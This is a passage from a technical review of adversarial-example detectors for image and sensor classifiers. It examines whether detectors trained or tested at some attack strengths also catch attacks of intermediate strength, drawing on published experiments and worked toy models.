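*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) applies two detectors to recordings of human movement rather than images. Each input is a series of sensor readings over time. One detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a whole series into steady waves of different frequencies. The other uses a wavelet transform, which also shows when each frequency occurs and so picks up brief disturbances. Both detectors measure how far each clean training series deviates from the average, and flag a new series that deviates more than nearly all of those.

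Averaged over six datasets, the detection rates were:

| Attack | Detector | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fourier | 57.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| FGSM | Wavelet | 44.0% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| BIM | Fourier | 57.1% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| BIM | Wavelet | 44.9% | 90.6% | 100% |

The wavelet detector improves steadily as epsilon increases. The Fourier detector is ahead at the smallest epsilon (0.01 in the tables, but 0.001 in the paper's text), then levels off at 83.3%, the average it would have if it caught everything on five datasets and nothing on the sixth.

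Kocal and colleagues trace the plateau to a dataset called BasicMotions. The Fourier detector flagged every clean series in that dataset as attacked, but none of the series attacked with BIM at an epsilon of 0.1. The share it flagged therefore fell as epsilon rose from zero, and increasing epsilon to as much as 0.2 did not fix the problem. An average over datasets can hide this kind of failure.

Across the six datasets, the Fourier detector flagged an average of about 24% of clean series and the wavelet detector about 6%. The Fourier detector's lead at the smallest epsilon, 0.01, may therefore be due more to its tendency to flag series whether or not they were attacked than to greater sensitivity to attacks.

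### Why fitting on clean data does not remove the problem

The detectors in Schöttle, Klingner and Kocal's experiments were not trained on attacks of any particular strength, but their detection rates still depend heavily on epsilon.

Clean inputs produce a range of scores, and the defender sets the detection threshold near the top of that range to keep false alarms rare. An attack is detected only if it pushes the score past the threshold. The weakest attack the detector can catch therefore depends on how varied the clean data are and how many false alarms the defender will accept. On KITTI, Klingner and colleagues detected 42% of FGSM attacks at an epsilon of 4 with a 5% false positive rate. Allowing a 20% false positive rate would have raised detection to about 90%, but they rejected that option because so many false alarms would make the detector impractical.

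The attacks to worry about are those below this limit that still fool the classifier, but tests often skip them. *A Few Large Shifts* measures the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier under l2 PGD at six budgets. Accuracy falls to 40% at a budget of 0.1, 6% at 0.2 and zero at 0.6. The paper tests its detector only at 0.6, where its AUC is 0.98. A detection result at 0.2 would have been more informative, because the attack already succeeds on most images there with a change a third of the size.

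Roth and colleagues use the smallest epsilon at which almost every attack succeeds. This choice has the same drawback, since it leaves out weaker attacks that succeed on, say, half of all images.

### Signals that fade as attacks grow

The detectors discussed so far typically rely on a signal that starts weak and grows with attack strength, but some signals start strong and then weaken. *A Few Large Shifts* allows a direct comparison because its detector combines one signal of each kind, both fitted using only clean images.

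The first, Recovery Testing, uses small networks that try to reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last one. On a clean image the reconstruction is fairly accurate. An attack tends to upset the relation between layers, so the error grows. The second, Logit-layer Testing, alters the input slightly and checks whether the classifier's output moves a lot compared with its internal features. Leaving out small constants, the score is an average of

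log( H × Δoutput / Δfeatures )

over the alterations. H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the classifier is undecided between classes and near zero when it is sure of one.

In the paper's tests of FGSM, PGD and two other attacks, Recovery Testing generally improved as epsilon increased, while Logit-layer Testing often declined. The H term in the Logit-layer Testing formula may explain its decline. An attack that barely succeeds leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low and H is high. A stronger attack can move the image deep into the wrong class, where confidence is high again and H drops. The paper doesn't test this explanation at each epsilon, but it does show how much the score relies on H. At an epsilon of 0.02, removing H cut the AUC of Logit-layer Testing against PGD from 0.99 to 0.59.

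Measurements by Roth and colleagues fit the same account. They moved images in a straight line from their clean versions to their attacked versions and measured each point's distance from the nearest class boundary. Clean images were on average 0.27 away in l2 distance. The class changed 43% of the way along on average, where the distance is zero by definition. At the end of the line, attacked images were 0.37 from the nearest boundary, slightly further than clean ones. A detector that looked for images unusually close to a boundary would therefore do best against an attack that stopped near the middle of the line, and would be useless against one that reached the end.

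Feature Squeezing, which simplifies an image and checks whether the prediction changes, is a less direct example. In Roth and colleagues' comparison, it detected all the C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 55% of the l-infinity PGD attacks, with a false positive rate under 5% in both cases. Its developers suspected that simplifying an image works better against small changes. If simplification removes the attack, the two predictions differ and the detector flags the image, but if the attack is large enough to survive, both predictions are wrong in the same way and the attack is missed. Because the two attacks differ in type as well as size, the comparison can't show whether size caused the difference in detection.

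### How a gap opens in the middle

A detector that combines a signal that weakens as attacks get stronger with one that grows should, in principle, detect both the weakest and the strongest attacks. Whether it also detects attacks of intermediate strength depends on how much the two signals overlap.

*A Few Large Shifts* combines its two scores by first converting each to a standard scale, on which clean images average 0 and about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. It then squares the two values and adds them. If the two values are independent for clean images, a threshold of 5.99 on the sum gives a 5% false positive rate.

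Suppose that, for some attack, the fading signal falls from 3 to 0 as epsilon increases, while the growing signal rises from 0 to 3 at the same pace. These numbers are invented:

| Attack strength | Fading signal | Growing signal | Combined score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 3.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 | Yes |
| Fairly weak | 2.25 | 0.75 | 5.63 | No |
| Middle | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 | No |
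| Fairly strong | 0.75 | 2.25 | 5.63 | No |
| Strongest | 0.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | Yes |

The detector catches the weakest and strongest attacks but misses all three in between. Testing it only at the two ends would not reveal this gap. If the growing signal rose sooner, so that both signals were 2.5 in the middle, the combined score there would be 12.5 and the gap would disappear. Two complementary signals therefore cover the whole range only if the second becomes strong before the first fades.

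In the real sweep, the overlap seems to have been adequate. The combined score's AUC generally rose with epsilon and varied more smoothly than either component's, with no reported dip at intermediate values. But the sweep covered only one classifier on one dataset, and AUC can stay high while a fixed threshold fails, as happened with one of Sterneck and colleagues' detectors.

A supervised detector trained only on faint and strong attacks could develop the same gap. It could learn a separate cue for each, and neither cue would necessarily work on attacks of intermediate strength.

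### Attacks that overshoot

A stronger attack can also escape detection by moving the image into a region that looks normal. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, adds a "null" class to a classifier for inputs that belong to none of the real classes. An ordinary classifier has to assign every possible image to some class, so its classes cover large areas that contain no real examples and border directly on one another. A null class can fill the space between them and catch attacked images as they move from one class to another.

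Roos trained these classifiers on MNIST digits and three kinds of artificial null image: random noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. He used no attacked images in training. The best versions assigned nearly all attacked images to the null class, while accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%.

He illustrates the idea with images of only three pixels, and this toy case also shows why a stronger attack is not always easier to catch. In a "down ramp", two neighbouring pixels have values of 2/3 and 1/3. In an "up ramp" they have values of 1/3 and 2/3. Each value may vary by up to 0.05, and an ideal classifier treats everything else as null. Now take the down ramp (2/3, 1/3, 0) and let an attacker lower the first pixel by epsilon and raise the second by the same amount, leaving the third alone:

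| Epsilon | Ideal classifier's answer | Attack detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Down ramp | No, but the answer is still right |
| 0.05 to 0.28 | Null | Yes |
| 0.28 to 0.38 | Up ramp | No |
| Above 0.38 | Null | Yes |

As the attack gets stronger, the detector starts to catch it, then misses it, then catches it again, even though the attack's direction never changes and the classifier is as good as it could be. The detector would succeed at strengths 0.2 and 0.5, so testing only those two would miss its failure at 1/3, where the attacked image is a perfect up ramp.

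In this toy task, the image at 1/3 is no longer an adversarial example, because its true class has changed along with the classifier's answer. No detector that sees only the finished image could do better. But a real trained classifier may also assign to a digit some images that no person would read as that digit. An attack can then produce such an image at some intermediate strength and pass as clean without changing the true class.

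## Does success at two strengths imply success between them?

Success at two strengths does not, in general, imply success between them. A detector can pass every clean image, flag every attack at 2/255 and 8/255, and miss every attack at 5/255. Some conditions rule out such a gap, either by limiting how the detector's score for an image changes as the attack on it grows or by limiting how scores are distributed across many images.

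### One image along a straight line

Before clipping, the FGSM versions of an image x lie on a ray that starts at x. The version at strength t is x + t·v, where v is the sign of the classifier's gradient.

Suppose the detector's score is linear, meaning that it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x + t·v) = s(x) + t · (w · v)

Here w is the list of weights, and w · v is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of v. As t grows, the score changes at the constant rate w · v, so at any strength between a and b it lies between the scores at a and b. If both of those exceed the threshold, the score in between does too. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same algebra to explain why linear classifiers are easy to fool. If an image has n values and the weights have average size m, an attack aimed at the score shifts it by ε·m·n, which is large when n is large.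 With a detector, the attack follows the classifier's gradient rather than the detector's weights, so w · v may be positive, negative or close to zero.

The argument does not require linearity. The alarm region is the set of strengths at which the score exceeds the threshold. Alarms at any two strengths guarantee alarms at every strength between them exactly when this region is an interval, meaning a single unbroken stretch of the ray. This condition holds if the score only rises, or if it rises to a single peak and then falls, but it may fail if the score dips and recovers.

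An invented score shows how badly this can go. Let the score on the ray be t(t − 4)(t − 5), with an alarm above 1:

| Strength t | 0 (clean) | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 12 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 | 96 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The detector flags attacks at strengths from about 0.05 to 3.78 and from about 5.17 upwards. At 4.5, it scores the attacked image as cleaner than the clean image. Yet the score classifies every example correctly, by a wide margin, in a training set of clean images and attacks at strengths 2 and 8, so that set provides no evidence against it.

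### Attacks that leave the line

Real attacks often depart from the ray, and then even a linear detector can have a gap.

Clipping is one reason a detector can catch an attack at two strengths but miss it at a strength between them. For example, a linear detector might score an image with three pixel values, with the score starting at 0. As the attack strength t grows, the first value raises the score by 3 per unit until it reaches its limit at t = 2. The second lowers the score by 2 per unit until it reaches its limit at t = 5. The third raises the score by 1 per unit and never reaches a limit. The score is then 4 at t = 2, 2 at t = 4, 1 at t = 5 and 4 again at t = 8. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector catches the attack at t = 2 and t = 8 but misses it at t = 4.

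This effect depends on pixels that start close to black or white but not fully at either. A fully black pixel doesn't bend the path, because an attack can't darken it at any strength and can brighten it freely. Clipping should therefore matter little on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is fully black or white, and more on photographs with large dark or bright areas.

PGD can leave the ray even without clipping, because its path bends. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same image at the same budget, the results reached similar losses but lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions. If two runs at one budget can end up at right angles, so can a run at 4/255 and a run at 8/255. A detector can then succeed at two strengths and fail between them. For example, a detector that raises an alarm only when the first pixel changes by more than 1 would catch attacks of strength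 2 and 8 that change that pixel, but miss an attack of strength 4 that changes only the second.

Mądry and colleagues also measured the classifier's loss along the straight line between two such end points and found that it dipped in the middle. If a detector's score followed the loss, it would dip there too, but an attacker need not use the images on that line.

### How straight real scores are

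Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits for one image of a handwritten 4 as they varied epsilon along its FGSM direction. The logits were roughly piecewise linear in epsilon, and the wrong classifications held over a wide range of values. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy long, continuous stretches of this line rather than small, scattered pockets. If detector scores behave the same way, a detector that flags attacks at two strengths will usually flag those in between.

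Later measurements support the linear picture mainly for small attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a linear approximation to predict, for each MNIST test image, the smallest epsilon that would fool the network. The predictions were close when that epsilon was small and became less reliable as it grew.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, so its output along a line is made of straight pieces. The paper's algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where two pieces meet. The lines from clean images to their FGSM versions crossed many pieces. On an ordinary MNIST network, they typically had about a third more pieces for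 their length than lines in random directions. The gradient at the clean image, which FGSM relies on, differed from the gradients further along the line by more than 250% on average.

This undermines the linear argument as a proof but does not show that gaps are common. A score can change slope many times and still stay above the threshold. A gap opens only when the score falls below the threshold and then recovers, which happens much less often than a change in slope. The long continuous stretches that Goodfellow and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the many changes in slope that Sotoudeh and Thakur found.

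For a detector built from ReLU units, ExactLine would answer the question one image at a time. The score on each straight piece is lowest at one of the ends, so checking the break points covers all the strengths in between. The algorithm often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Sampling is less safe. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision, varying the distance to the other plane. Inside a long stretch where the advice was "weak left", they found a short stretch of "strong left" that a plot of evenly spaced samples had missed. An exact result still applies only to the images and directions checked.

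### A trained network with a gap in the middle

The clearest real case comes from classifiers, not detectors. Adversarial training with FGSM takes little compute but sometimes fails through catastrophic overfitting. Within about one pass through the data, the classifier becomes better at resisting FGSM and loses all resistance to PGD.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with shortened versions of the FGSM perturbation. The classifier had been trained with FGSM at 8/255 and broke down at about the thirteenth epoch. Before the breakdown, longer perturbations lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255, and rose again towards the full length. The network was right on most clean images and at the training strength but wrong in between, because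 a new class boundary had formed across the line from the clean image to the fully perturbed one.

Two other papers describe the same pattern. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) calls it decision boundary distortion, in which a model resists the largest perturbation but fails against smaller ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) deliberately caused the breakdown by using oversized steps. The breakdown appeared first on the training images with the steepest gradients, and the loss on those images peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget.

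So gradient training can produce a network that is correct at both ends of a ray and wrong between them. That doesn't mean detectors often fail this way. In adversarial training, the attack is recomputed as the classifier changes, so the classifier can learn to steer the attack in a useless direction. A detector trained on a fixed set of attacked images can't influence the attack this way. Even in adversarial training, the breakdown doesn't always leave a gap between strengths. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with a one-step version of DeepFool, the classifier again lost its resistance to PGD, but longer perturbations remained more damaging than shorter ones.

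### From one image to many

Detection rates describe a whole population of images, so the rate can hold between two strengths even if the score of an occasional image dips. The simplest model of this is an idealised one that uses bell curves, with numbers chosen to make the calculation easy.

Suppose a detector's scores for clean inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack of strength ε raises the mean to ε without changing the spread. Half the inputs are clean and half are attacked. Training picks the threshold that makes the fewest errors on the training data, which is the score at which clean and attacked inputs are equally common. This is halfway between the two means, so it is 4 for attacks at strength 8 and 1 for attacks at strength 2.

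If the attacked half is an even mix of strengths 2 and 8, almost none of the attacks at 8 score low enough to affect the threshold. The attacks at 2 now make up only a quarter of all inputs, so the threshold rises to 1 + (ln 2)/2, or about 1.35, the score that an attack at 2 is twice as likely to produce as a clean input.

| Trained at | Threshold | False positives | Detection at 2 | Detection at 4 | Detection at 8 |
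|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 and 8 | 1.35 | 8.9% | 74.3% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The detector trained at strengths 2 and 8 together catches 99.6% of attacks at the unseen strength of 4, so interpolation works here without special effort. The table also reproduces the asymmetry Metzen and colleagues found, since the detector trained only at 8 is nearly useless at 2, while the one trained only at 2 does well at every higher strength tested.

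All three detectors use the same score and differ only in where they put the threshold, so their AUC is identical, about 0.92 for attacks at strength 2. If each were set to a 5% false positive rate, they would be identical and detect 64% of attacks at strength 2 and 99% at strength 4. Adding strong attacks to the training set lowered detection at strength 2 from 84.1% to 74.3% only because it moved the threshold. The model can't explain results like those of Sterneck and colleagues, where the AUC of some detectors fell sharply at low strengths, because those detectors must have learned a different score.

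The property behind the good result is the monotone likelihood ratio. Take any two strengths and divide the probability density of a score under the stronger attack by its density under the weaker one. The property holds if this ratio never falls as the score rises, in other words if a higher score always counts as evidence for a stronger attack. For the bell curves above, with ε₂ greater than ε₁, the ratio is

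exp( (ε₂ − ε₁)·s − (ε₂² − ε₁²)/2 )

which rises with s. The Karlin-Rubin theorem then gives a strong conclusion. If clean inputs count as strength zero, a simple threshold on the score detects at least as many attacks, at every strength above zero, as any other test on that score with the same false positive rate. The detection rate also never falls as strength rises, so a detector that works at 2 works at least as well at 4.

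For interpolation alone, a weaker property is enough. The share of attacks that score above the threshold in use must not fall between the two trained strengths and then recover. Scores that fall as attacks get stronger, such as those based on the classifier's uncertainty, can break both properties. A defender cannot confirm either property from results at strengths 2 and 8, because both concern the strengths in between.

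### Why an intermediate strength is not a mixture

*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) considers a model trained on several domains, or sources of data. It proves a limit on the model's error for unseen domains in or near the convex hull of the training domains, which is the set of all their mixtures. This limit would cover a detector trained at 2/255 and 8/255 and tested at 4/255 only if the 4/255 data lay in or near the hull of the other two, and being an intermediate strength does not guarantee that.

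Success at two strengths does not imply success between them. A mixture of the two domains contains only images attacked at 2/255 or 8/255, so it has none attacked at 4/255, whatever the proportions. Mixing the domains can be confused with averaging images pixel by pixel, which does turn the 2/255 and 8/255 FGSM versions of one image into its 5/255 version, apart from clipping. The detector with the score t(t − 4)(t − 5) catches every attack in every mixture of strengths 2 and 8, and none at 4.5.

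The theorem does allow for domains outside the hull, at a price. In slightly changed notation, it states

error on the unseen domain ≤ weighted training error + γ + Δ + label mismatch

γ is the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture, and Δ is the largest distance between any two training domains. Both distances are twice the largest gap between the probabilities that two domains give to the same event, counting only events that the available detectors can pick out. They run from 0 to 2. The label mismatch measures how far the domains disagree about the right label for the same input.

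Suppose each domain in the bell-curve model is half clean inputs and half attacks at one strength, and the detectors are thresholds on the score. Then Δ for strengths 2 and 8 is about 1.00, and γ for strength 4 is about 0.68. These add up to 1.68, but the error can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The detector trained on both strengths still makes errors on fewer than 5% of inputs at strength 4, so detection can succeed even when the theorem gives no guarantee.

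Albuquerque and colleagues derive a simpler result, without γ or the mismatch term, for unseen domains that lie inside the hull and share one labelling rule with the other domains. Neither assumption holds in the bell-curve model, where the labelling rule changes with attack strength. An input with a score of 3 is about 98% likely to be an attack if attacks come at strength 2, but less than 0.1% likely if they come at strength 8. Full images carry more information than a single score, so the rules may differ less in practice.

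They also suggest training on more varied domains, so that an unseen one is more likely to fall inside the hull. More variety helps with attack strengths too, but because it puts trained strengths closer to the unseen ones. Attacks at 4 are never a mixture of attacks at other strengths, but they closely resemble attacks at 3.9. In the bell-curve model, if the training strengths are 0.2 apart, every strength between them is within about 0.04 of its nearest trained neighbour. On the same scale, 4 was 0.68 from the nearest mixture of 2 and 8.

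### Limiting how fast the score can change

If nearby attack strengths produce similar images and the detector's score can change only so fast, a detector that succeeds at one strength would also succeed at nearby ones. A score is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the l2 distance between them, so L limits how steep the score can be.

On an FGSM ray, moving from ε to ε′ changes each of the image's d values by |ε − ε′|, so the score changes by at most

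L · |ε − ε′| · √d

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. The midpoint between 2/255 and 8/255 is 5/255, and its distance from either end is (3/255) × √3072, or about 0.65. If the score at one of the trained strengths exceeds the threshold by more than 0.65L, the detector must also catch the attack at 5/255. If the scores at both trained strengths exceed it by that much, the detector catches every strength between them. The guarantee still holds with clipping, which only shortens the distances.

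A detector that meets the condition at both strengths must also flag the clean image. The clean image and its version at the weaker strength, 2/255, are about 0.43 apart. If the detector passes the clean image, its score at 2/255 can therefore exceed the threshold by at most 0.43L, which is less than the required 0.65L.

A less demanding condition also works. The detector has no gap if m₁ + m₂ is greater than 1.30L, where m₁ and m₂ are the margins at the two trained strengths and 1.30 is the approximate distance between 2/255 and 8/255. At a distance r from the weaker end, the score exceeds the threshold by at least m₁ − L·r and by at least m₂ − L·(1.30 − r). The larger of these two bounds is at least their average, (m₁ + m₂ − 1.30L)/2, which is positive when the condition holds. Since m₁ is at most 0.43L, m₂ must be at least 0.87L to meet this condition. The score can rise by at most 1.74L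 between the clean image and 8/255, so it has to climb, on average, at least half as fast as L allows.

PGD requires larger margins because the distances between examples at different strengths are larger. If a 5/255 attack and a 2/255 attack both use their full budgets at right angles to each other, they are about 1.17 apart, compared with 0.65 on the FGSM ray. Larger images also increase the distances. With 150,528 values per image, the usual size for VGG16, the midpoint on the FGSM ray is 4.6 from the examples on either side.

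### Why real networks rarely meet the condition

This guarantee requires an upper bound on L, and the available bounds for ordinary networks are far too high. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that any feed-forward network built from standard layers, other than attention layers, has a finite L after training, but nobody knows its value. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a bound that takes little computation, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can, which is usually far too pessimistic.

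The product also grows quickly with depth. Each block in a residual network adds the output of its inner branch to the block's input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the block's bound as 1 plus the bound of its inner branch. If every inner branch has a bound of 1, fifteen blocks in a row have a bound of 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a simple upper bound of 2,042 and a tighter one of 801 for a small MNIST classifier, but the largest value measured on test images was 18.9. Even using the tighter bound, a detector with similar figures would need an average slope of about 400 to meet the half-of-L condition, roughly twenty times the largest measured value. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also finds the simple upper bound too loose to be of practical value, and recommends tracking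 a lower bound instead. A lower bound may describe the network's behaviour better, but it can't support this guarantee because the true L may be higher.

Engineers can also build networks with a small L from the start by limiting how much each layer may stretch its input, but this limits the margins too. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) labels 81.6% of clean images correctly. It labels 70.6% correctly with a proof that no change of l2 size 0.14 can alter the answer. That share falls to 57.2% at 0.28 and 42.5% at 0.42, and all three sizes are well short of 0.65. A detector has much less room for a margin than this classifier, which tells ten kinds of object apart, because a detector has to separate an image from a faintly altered copy of itself.

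A Lipschitz limit can also be used without training the detector on attacks of any strength. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses the classifier's margin, the lead of its top class over the runner-up. Suppose an attack of l2 size at most r changes the answer from class k to class j. On the clean image, j scored no higher than k. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of class scores, the gap between the two scores can change by at most √2·L·r, so j leads k by no more than that on the attacked image. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of √2·L·r or less therefore catches every successful attack of size up to r, including those at intermediate strengths.

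The detectors also raise false alarms, because many clean images have small margins too. For standard pre-trained networks L is unknown, so the paper estimates it separately for each input, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the budget, and the guarantee covered between 62% and 82% of those attacks. At an l2 budget of 0.5, however, one of the two detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier cut that to 32.2% while detection stayed at 99% or more. An l-infinity attack that uses its full budget of 8/255 has an l2 size of 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 budget in that test.

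## Does training on several strengths cover the ones in between?

The most obvious way to prevent a gap in detection between two trained strengths is to train on more strengths. A direct test would train one detector on PGD at both 2/255 and 8/255, test it at 4/255, and compare it with a detector trained at 4/255. We know of no published experiment of this kind, although one could easily be in an appendix.

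The most relevant experiments train detectors on several attack strengths but test them only at those strengths or above. They can show whether mixing strengths harms a detector, but not how well it handles the strengths in between. Other methods train on a continuous range of strengths, and one of them includes a test that limits how badly the system can fail at any strength in that range.

### A detector that counts neighbours

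In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to recognise attacked images. LID measures how quickly a point gains neighbours as the search radius grows. When points are evenly spread, doubling the radius brings in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet (radius squared) and eight times as many in a solid block (radius cubed). LID is an estimate of that exponent.

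The formula uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an input x to its k nearest neighbours in a sample of data, where r_k is the largest:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ / r_k ) )⁻¹

With k = 4, distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an LID of about 1.7. Distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give about 5.8, because the neighbours lie closer to the outer edge, as points do in high-dimensional spaces.

The detector computes LID from the outputs of each layer of the classifier and learns to combine these values into one score per image. If an attack moves an image away from the region where clean images lie, the image's neighbourhood should differ in at least some layers. The training data also include images with random noise, so that the detector learns to tell attacks from harmless disturbance.

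Ma and colleagues trained their detector on C&W attacks with kappa at 0. Other researchers soon found that attacks with a higher kappa could get past the detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, asked whether training on those attacks would fix the problem.

### The cost of mixing five strengths

Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, as a static attacker would, with kappa at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. They trained one detector at each kappa and tested it at the same value. Then they trained a detector on all five values together. These are the detection rates for C&W:

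| Kappa | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained at the same kappa | 58.6% | 53.8% | 36.8% | 31.5% | 48.9% |
| MNIST, trained on all five | 44.8% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 31.9% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained at the same kappa | 89.2% | 65.4% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on all five | 44.6% | 43.1% | 42.7% | 43.7% | 41.7% |

Adding four more attack strengths (kappa values) to the training set halved detection at kappa 0 on CIFAR-10. Every strength tested was also in the training set, so the drop came from mixing strengths in training, not from a failure to interpolate between them.

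Mixing also doesn't harm detection in every case. Lu and colleagues conclude that it ruins the detector, which is fair for C&W on CIFAR-10 at kappa 0 and 10. From kappa 20 upwards, the mixed detector did about as well as the detectors trained at a single kappa, which were already poor. Mixing made little difference for EAD either, a relative of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. In one version of EAD, detection at kappa 0 on CIFAR-10 was 42.9% both before and after mixing. Across all the attacks and kappas on that dataset, the mixed detector caught between 41% and 45%, so it did little better on easy cases than on hard ones.

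Lu and colleagues give no false positive rates, so a badly placed threshold could account for part of the drop. It can't account for all of it, because the AUC at kappa 0 on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 0.99 to 0.84. The detector learned a score that was worse at separating these attacks from clean images, unlike in the bell-curve model of the previous section, where adding strong attacks moved the threshold but left the AUC unchanged.

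On MNIST, attacks in the middle of the kappa range are hard to detect even when the detector is trained and tested at the same kappa. Detection falls to 31.5% at kappa 30, where the AUC also dips, and then recovers to 48.9% at 40. A future test that held out kappa 20 should therefore compare its result with 36.8%, the detection rate for a detector trained at that value. A detector trained at 0 and 40 that caught 37% of attacks at 20 would have interpolated about as well as could be expected, even though it missed most of them.

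### Why mixing might hurt

Lu and colleagues call the result surprising and do not test an explanation. The harder attacks may have dominated training, since four fifths of the attacked images in the mixed set had a kappa of 10 or more. If different layers are most useful at kappa 0, training would favour the layers suited to the harder attacks, and detection of the easier kappa 0 attacks would get worse. This fits the pattern on CIFAR-10, where detection got worse only at the lower kappas.

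The signal may also change direction as kappa changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer's LID is about 10 for clean images, 14 for attacks at kappa 0 and 6 for attacks at kappa 40. A detector trained at either kappa alone could use this layer well, but one trained on both could not if its score is a weighted sum of LID values, because a positive weight would miss the attacks at kappa 40 and a negative weight would miss those at kappa 0. A more flexible detector could learn to flag values well above or below 10, but an attack at an intermediate kappa might have an LID near 10 and be missed.

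The number of attacked images is a less likely cause. The mixed set had five times as many, and if the number of clean images did not grow to match, the detector would have become more likely to flag any given image as attacked, so detection would have risen. Plotting each layer's LID against kappa and refitting the mixed detector with a more flexible model would help considerably in distinguishing between the first two explanations.

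Mixing does not harm every detector. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a detector that breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies and positions, then feeds the results to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. One experiment on MNIST divided 5,000 attacked training images equally among 5, 10 or 15 types of attack. With 15 types, the detector saw only 333 examples of each, yet its accuracy stayed close to 100% on most types and was lowest on DeepFool, at about 87%. The experiment varied the type of attack, not its strength, and MNIST is an easy dataset for detection. Still, the result suggests that the damage in Lu and colleagues' experiment came more from LID, or from how the detector combined LID values, than from mixing itself.

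### Training on a spread of forged noise

A list of training strengths leaves spaces between its entries however long it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, replace the list with a random spread of artificial noise. The detector trains on clean images and on clean images with forged noise, and never on an actual attacked image. The procedure has four steps:

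1. Run FGSM on about 1,000 images, subtract the originals, and fit a multivariate Gaussian to the differences. The fit records the average change to each pixel value (μ) and how the changes vary together (Σ). It is only an approximation, since FGSM moves a pixel value either up or down by epsilon and rarely by anything in between.
2. For each training batch i, shift both at random: μᵢ = μ + αᵢ·mᵢ and Σᵢ = Σ + βᵢ·Vᵢ. Here mᵢ and Vᵢ are a vector and a matrix of random numbers, αᵢ lies between −3 and 3, and βᵢ lies between 0 and 0.005.
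3. Draw noise from the shifted Gaussian and apply a mask that erases it from most pixels. The mask keeps pixels that lie in a visually important region and also on a sharp edge.
4. Add the masked noise to half the images in the batch, label those as attacked, and train the detector to pick them out.

The masks are meant to help detect attacks that use generative models. These attacks tend to concentrate their changes in detailed parts of the image. Removing the edge filter lowered the AUC against Diff-Attack, which uses an image-generating diffusion model, from 0.92 to 0.52.

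On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Perturbation Forgery's AUC was between 0.986 and 0.994 against eight gradient-based and adaptive attacks at 4/255. EPS-AD, the diffusion-based detector mentioned earlier, scored higher on six of the eight, but it took 397 seconds to process 100 images, while Perturbation Forgery took about 5. Against five generative attacks, Perturbation Forgery's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92 when the attacker targeted both the detector and the classifier.

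### What the covering theorem proves

Wang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about "proximal" noise distributions. Two distributions P and Q are proximal if, under some measure of distance d, there exists a positive number r such that d(P, Q) < r. (They write ε for this number, but it is not the perturbation budget.)

As worded, the definition counts any two distributions at a finite distance as proximal, because r can be any number larger than that distance. If the distance is 5,000, one can choose r = 5,001. Even the noise from an invisible attack and the noise from one that makes the image unrecognisable are proximal. The definition would limit how far apart proximal distributions can be only if r were fixed in advance.

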